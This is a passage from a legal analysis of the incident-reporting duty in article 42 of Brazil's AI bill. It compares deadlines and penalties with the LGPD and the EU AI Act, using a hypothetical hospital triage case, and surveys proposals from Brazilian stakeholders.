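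| Date in 2029 | What is due | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 8 June | Notice to the ANPD and to patients | LGPD |
| Wednesday 13 June | Hospital's declaration to the ANPD that it has told the patients | LGPD |
| Thursday 14 June | Report to the sectoral authority, if it chose three business days | Brazil's bill |
| Thursday 21 June | Provider's report of the death, at the latest | EU AI Act |
| Friday 6 July | Last additions to the notice of 8 June | LGPD |

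The European deadline changes if the triage program is legally a medical device. Article 73 then requires a report only about breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and the manufacturer reports the death under the EU's medical device rules, which set a ten-day limit. If the attack on the program also led to a breach of data protection obligations, a report under article 73 could still be due by 26 June. The hospital would have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of the leak under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

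A European hospital and its supplier could therefore also have to file several reports, but the AI Act has rules to reduce duplication. Besides the exception for medical devices, it limits reporting by providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent duties under other EU laws. Article 42 of the Brazilian bill has no comparable rule.

### Two Brazilian reports and cumulative penalties

The Brazilian hospital would have to send at least two reports about the same attack. It would report the leak to the ANPD and the triage failure to the sectoral authority, probably Anvisa if the program is a medical device. If no sectoral authority covered the program, the ANPD could receive both reports as residual regulator, but under two sets of rules.

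The software's developer might have to send a third report, because article 42 applies to every AI agent. Under the LGPD, the developer must notify the ANPD only if it is a controller of the data.

The hospital would have to send both reports. Resolution 15 sets a three-day period unless specific legislation sets a different one, and article 42 sets none for data breaches. The reports would also differ in content, because the ANPD needs to know whose data leaked and how the hospital protected it, while the health regulator needs to know which patients received wrong scores and whether other hospitals use the same program.

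If the hospital sent neither report, it could face two fines, because penalties under the LGPD do not replace those in other specific laws (Article 52). A hospital group with revenue of R$1 billion in Brazil could be fined up to 2%, or R$20 million, for each failure, for a total of R$40 million on the more likely reading of the bill's ceiling. For a group with revenue above R$2.5 billion, the combined maximum would be R$100 million.

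Two fines for two missing reports are fairly easy to justify, since the hospital has breached separate duties to separate authorities. Two fines for the weak security that let the intruder in are harder to justify, because the hospital could argue that both authorities were punishing it for the same thing. The LINDB, a general Brazilian statute on applying the law, requires an authority setting a penalty to take into account earlier penalties of the same kind for the same facts. That could reduce the second fine but would not rule it out.

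## What do companies, civil society and experts dispute about the duty?

Few people have publicly argued about article 42 itself. Most of the debate on the bill concerns copyright, liability, facial recognition and the choice of regulator. Some proposals from that debate would change how incident reporting works, including some that do not mention it.

### How much attention the article has received

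By mid-2024, senators had filed six amendments to the bill. Gomes's summary for the committee suggests that none targeted the reporting duty, which he kept in his own version. One of the six, by Senator Astronauta Marcos Pontes, would have replaced the whole bill with a nine-chapter text that had no chapter on incidents. Gomes adopted only its general principles. The Senado Federal record eventually listed amendments numbered up to 244. A later amendment sought to limit article 42 to physical and material harm, but Gomes rejected it.

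Groups outside Congress have written little more about the article:

- Idec (2024), a consumer association, sent Gomes eleven points, none of them on incident reporting.
- CGI.br does not comment on the article in its March 2026 note.
- Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes new wording for much of the bill in seven chapters, but has no chapter on incidents.
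- FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide from the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, names a chapter after incident reporting. The chapter is about institutions and fines and hardly mentions reporting.
- The Brazilian Bar Institute, or IAB, includes incident reporting in a list of features that make the bill extremely complex. Its complaint is about the bill as a whole.

The Chamber's special committee held twelve hearings between May and September 2025, eleven of them with outside speakers. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, found that 33.1% of the speakers came from companies, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. The main topics were the balance between innovation and regulation, data centres, fundamental rights,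 copyright, and governance and digital sovereignty; incident reporting was not among them. It would have fitted best into the August hearing on governance, where more than half the speakers came from government and none from universities.

The bigger disputes were about the whole bill. Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta resisted it before the Senate vote. On the other side, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, argued in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that without regulation AI would reproduce structural discrimination. ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, worried about large firms buying up or controlling new competitors.

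Another likely reason for the silence is that article 42 leaves regulators to set the reporting deadline and the criteria for a serious incident, so companies have little to object to yet. Disputes may not start until an authority publishes a draft rule.

### Should the list of harms be open?

The senator who wanted a narrower article 42 found its references to rights, information and democracy ambiguous. Gomes had already faced a similar argument about the list of high-risk systems, when Senator Carlos Viana wanted to remove the authority's power to update it. Gomes replied that AI changes too quickly for Congress to keep up.

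CGI.br takes a middle position on the high-risk list. It wants the list to remain a set of examples, but with objective criteria, technical reasons for every addition and a reasonable time for firms to adapt. The same approach would suit article 42, which already partly follows it. The duty begins only once the sectoral authority has set criteria, so a firm could not be punished for misjudging what "serious" means before then. But the article does not require the authority to give reasons for its criteria or to give firms time to prepare.

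The meaning of "security" has attracted less comment. Idec argued for strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, and wrote that security failures in AI systems can come from poor data or machine learning itself, as well as from weak information security. In this broad sense, a benefits program that wrongly refuses claims because of bad data has a security failure even if nobody attacked it. But Idec was writing about compensation and did not apply the point to incident reports.

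Data Privacy Brasil favors letting the ANPD give the final administrative interpretation of the law. The ANPD could then choose between the narrow and broad readings of "security" for every sector, instead of leaving the choice to each sectoral authority.

### Should near misses and unexpected behaviour count?

The most developed proposal on this point comes from André Batista, a professor at the business school Insper. In *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, Batista (2025) proposed to the Chamber that the law define an "adverse event" as a failure, unexpected behaviour or other occurrence in an AI system that reveals a risk or has an adverse effect, even if no damage or security incident follows immediately. He defines an "adverse effect" as an unwanted, unintended or unexpected consequence that can harm people's rights or legitimate interests, even when they use the system as instructed.

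Batista's terms resemble those of medicines regulation. He also defines a "contraindication" as a situation in which a system is unsuitable because of its risks or technical limits. He would require developers to supply a plain-language document, similar to a medicine leaflet, with the system's purpose, limits, known adverse effects and a contact for reporting incidents. A deployer that modified the system would have to update the document.

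If a bank noticed that its fraud-detection program had begun to flag customers from one poor neighbourhood, and corrected it before freezing any account, this would be an adverse event under Batista's definition. The bank would probably not have to report it under article 42, because no serious violation of rights would have occurred. The two tests differ less where lives are at stake, since article 42 already covers a mere risk to life.

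Batista's amendments would not make firms report adverse events to an authority. They would change articles 4 (definitions), 18 (information for users) and 26 (impact assessments). Under his version of article 26, the continuing assessment of a high-risk system would include monitoring for adverse effects, limitations and incidents. The bank would have to monitor for these problems and update what it tells users, but article 42 would stay as it is.

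Batista argues that monitoring catches problems before they lead to lawsuits, damaged reputations or emergency measures. This argument is persuasive for a hospital or a bank but weaker for chatbots, which behave unexpectedly so often that a firm could spend much of its effort recording trivial events. The definition has no threshold of seriousness, although Batista says monitoring should be proportionate to the system's risk and the firm's size.

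Batista's proposal could also give companies an argument for not reporting some harms, which he may not have intended. His definition allows an adverse event to happen without a security incident. If Congress adopted it without changing article 42, a company whose system harmed people without being attacked could argue that this was an adverse event, not a security incident, and so did not have to be reported. Congress could avoid this by stating in article 42 that serious adverse events must also be reported.

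### Who should set the deadline?

The bill leaves the reporting deadline in article 42 to regulators, and none of these groups proposes a number of hours or days. They do disagree about how much the bill should leave to regulators.

Batista wants the law to set the general rules. He argues that otherwise each authority could create different requirements, which would hold back the market. His amendments do not include a deadline, but the argument applies especially to article 42, under which deadlines could differ between sectors.

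Data Privacy Brasil also argues that the current text risks conflicting rules and legal uncertainty, but it would give the ANPD the task of preventing them. Under its redraft, sectoral authorities could make specific rules only within parameters the ANPD had already set. By contrast, the Senate strengthened the sectoral authorities in November 2024. CGI.br supports a decentralised system that takes account of each sector's needs, with the ANPD as coordinator.

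Stronger central control would make deadlines more consistent, but it could delay the start of the duty. Data Privacy Brasil's redraft would require a public consultation, a hearing and a regulatory impact analysis before the ANPD issued any rule. A health regulator could not set its own deadline until the ANPD had issued its parameters, and hospitals would not have to report incidents until the regulator had set one. A default deadline in the law, which regulators could later change, would avoid this delay.

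### Publicity, trade secrets and self-incrimination

Article 42 contains no duty to inform the people affected. Of the proposals here, Batista's document for users comes closest to filling that gap, because firms would have to update it as they discovered new problems. Future users of a hospital's triage program could read about those problems, but a patient would not learn from the document that the program had already given him the wrong score.

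Idec wants transparency for all AI systems, whatever their risk, and would make the protection of intellectual property depend on its social function. Data Privacy Brasil's redraft, by contrast, keeps the Senate's protection of trade secrets, both when the ANPD decides what firms must publish about their use of AI and when it audits their systems. But the redraft would also require sectoral authorities to publish annual reports online, as the ANPD must already do. Those reports could give the number and type of incidents in each sector without naming firms.

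Article 49 of the Senate text also offers a possible compromise. It lets the ANPD accredit institutions to use data for audits and research, under rules that protect trade secrets and personal data. If the ANPD included incident reports in this data, researchers could look for patterns that no single sectoral authority would see.

CGI.br, citing the Grok images, wants regulators to be able to ban a system if an inspection or penalty procedure proves that its developer has repeatedly failed to prevent prohibited uses. A developer's own incident reports would be obvious evidence of repetition, but neither CGI.br nor Batista discusses whether a firm's reports could be used against it. The threat of a ban gives a developer a reason to fix the system, but also a reason not to report the second or third incident.

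### Lighter rules for small firms

Participants in the debate broadly agree that small firms should have lighter duties under the bill. Batista says start-ups should not have the same level of obligation as large multinationals, and CGI.br calls proportionate regulation essential for innovation. Gomes included different criteria for small businesses and start-ups in his 2024 version of the bill as an incentive.

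It is unclear how far the bill's concessions to small firms extend to incident reports. Article 67 provides different criteria for AI systems offered by small firms and start-ups, if those firms help to develop the national technology industry. A small clinic that buys a diagnostic program is a deployer and does not offer a system, so the article would probably not help it. Article 7 lets authorities vary deadlines by firm size, but only for explaining decisions to the people affected.

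The sectoral authority could give small firms more time to report under article 42, as the ANPD does for data breaches. This is easier to defend than an exemption, because the harm from a faulty diagnostic program does not depend on the size of the clinic.

Idec objected to a different exemption in the spring 2024 draft, which left most systems based on open and free formats entirely outside the law. Idec warned that this would leave consumers unprotected and encourage developers to choose such formats to escape liability. The Senate text replaced the exemption with simplified regimes, which addresses part of the objection.

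### One channel or several?

ANPD's *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados* found that the bill and the LGPD interact at several points. The hospital's two reports about the same attack are an example.

FIEMG comes closest to asking for a shared channel. It says, without mentioning incident reports, that the SIA will need integrated information systems and clear rules for cooperation between authorities. Data Privacy Brasil would give the ANPD priority in opening inspections and let it invite sectoral authorities to take part. But its redraft of articles 46 to 49 does not require those authorities to pass incident reports to the ANPD, so the ANPD might not know about an incident that it has the first right to investigate.

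The Senate text requires members of the SIA to immediately tell Cade, the competition authority, about anything they find during inspections that may concern it. A similar sentence added to article 42 could require the authority that receives a report to share it with the ANPD, so firms would not have to send a second copy.

Article 41 also allows AI agents to form self-regulatory associations, which may receive information about AI risks and suggest criteria for when to involve the authorities. Industry could therefore help shape the threshold for reporting.

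The dispute over double penalties is more explicit. In *Emenda*, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed that sectoral authorities apply the bill's penalties, and only where no other law already punishes the same conduct. FIEMG warns businesses that the text the Senate passed still allows penalties for one act under the AI law, the LGPD and the consumer code. The amendment would have helped a hospital facing two fines for the same weak security, but probably not one that failed to send two different reports.

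### Can the authorities act on the reports?

FIEMG praises the sectoral authorities for their technical knowledge but expects their expertise in AI to be uneven, and it calls for coordinated training. The central bank knows how banks manage risk, and Anvisa knows medical devices, but their staff may not be able to work out why a particular model failed.

Participants in the hearings were still divided over whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and Anatel, according to Rodrigues and colleagues. A new agency could gather specialists in one place but would lack the sectoral authorities' experience. Data Privacy Brasil prefers to keep the existing regulators and make them cooperate, and says their annual reports would show how well each is doing.

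Neither FIEMG nor CGI.br gives figures for staff or budgets. The authority's workload could be heavy, because article 42 covers systems of every risk level and may require several agents to report the same incident. An authority with few specialists could set a high threshold for seriousness, but it would then receive fewer of the early warnings the duty is meant to provide.
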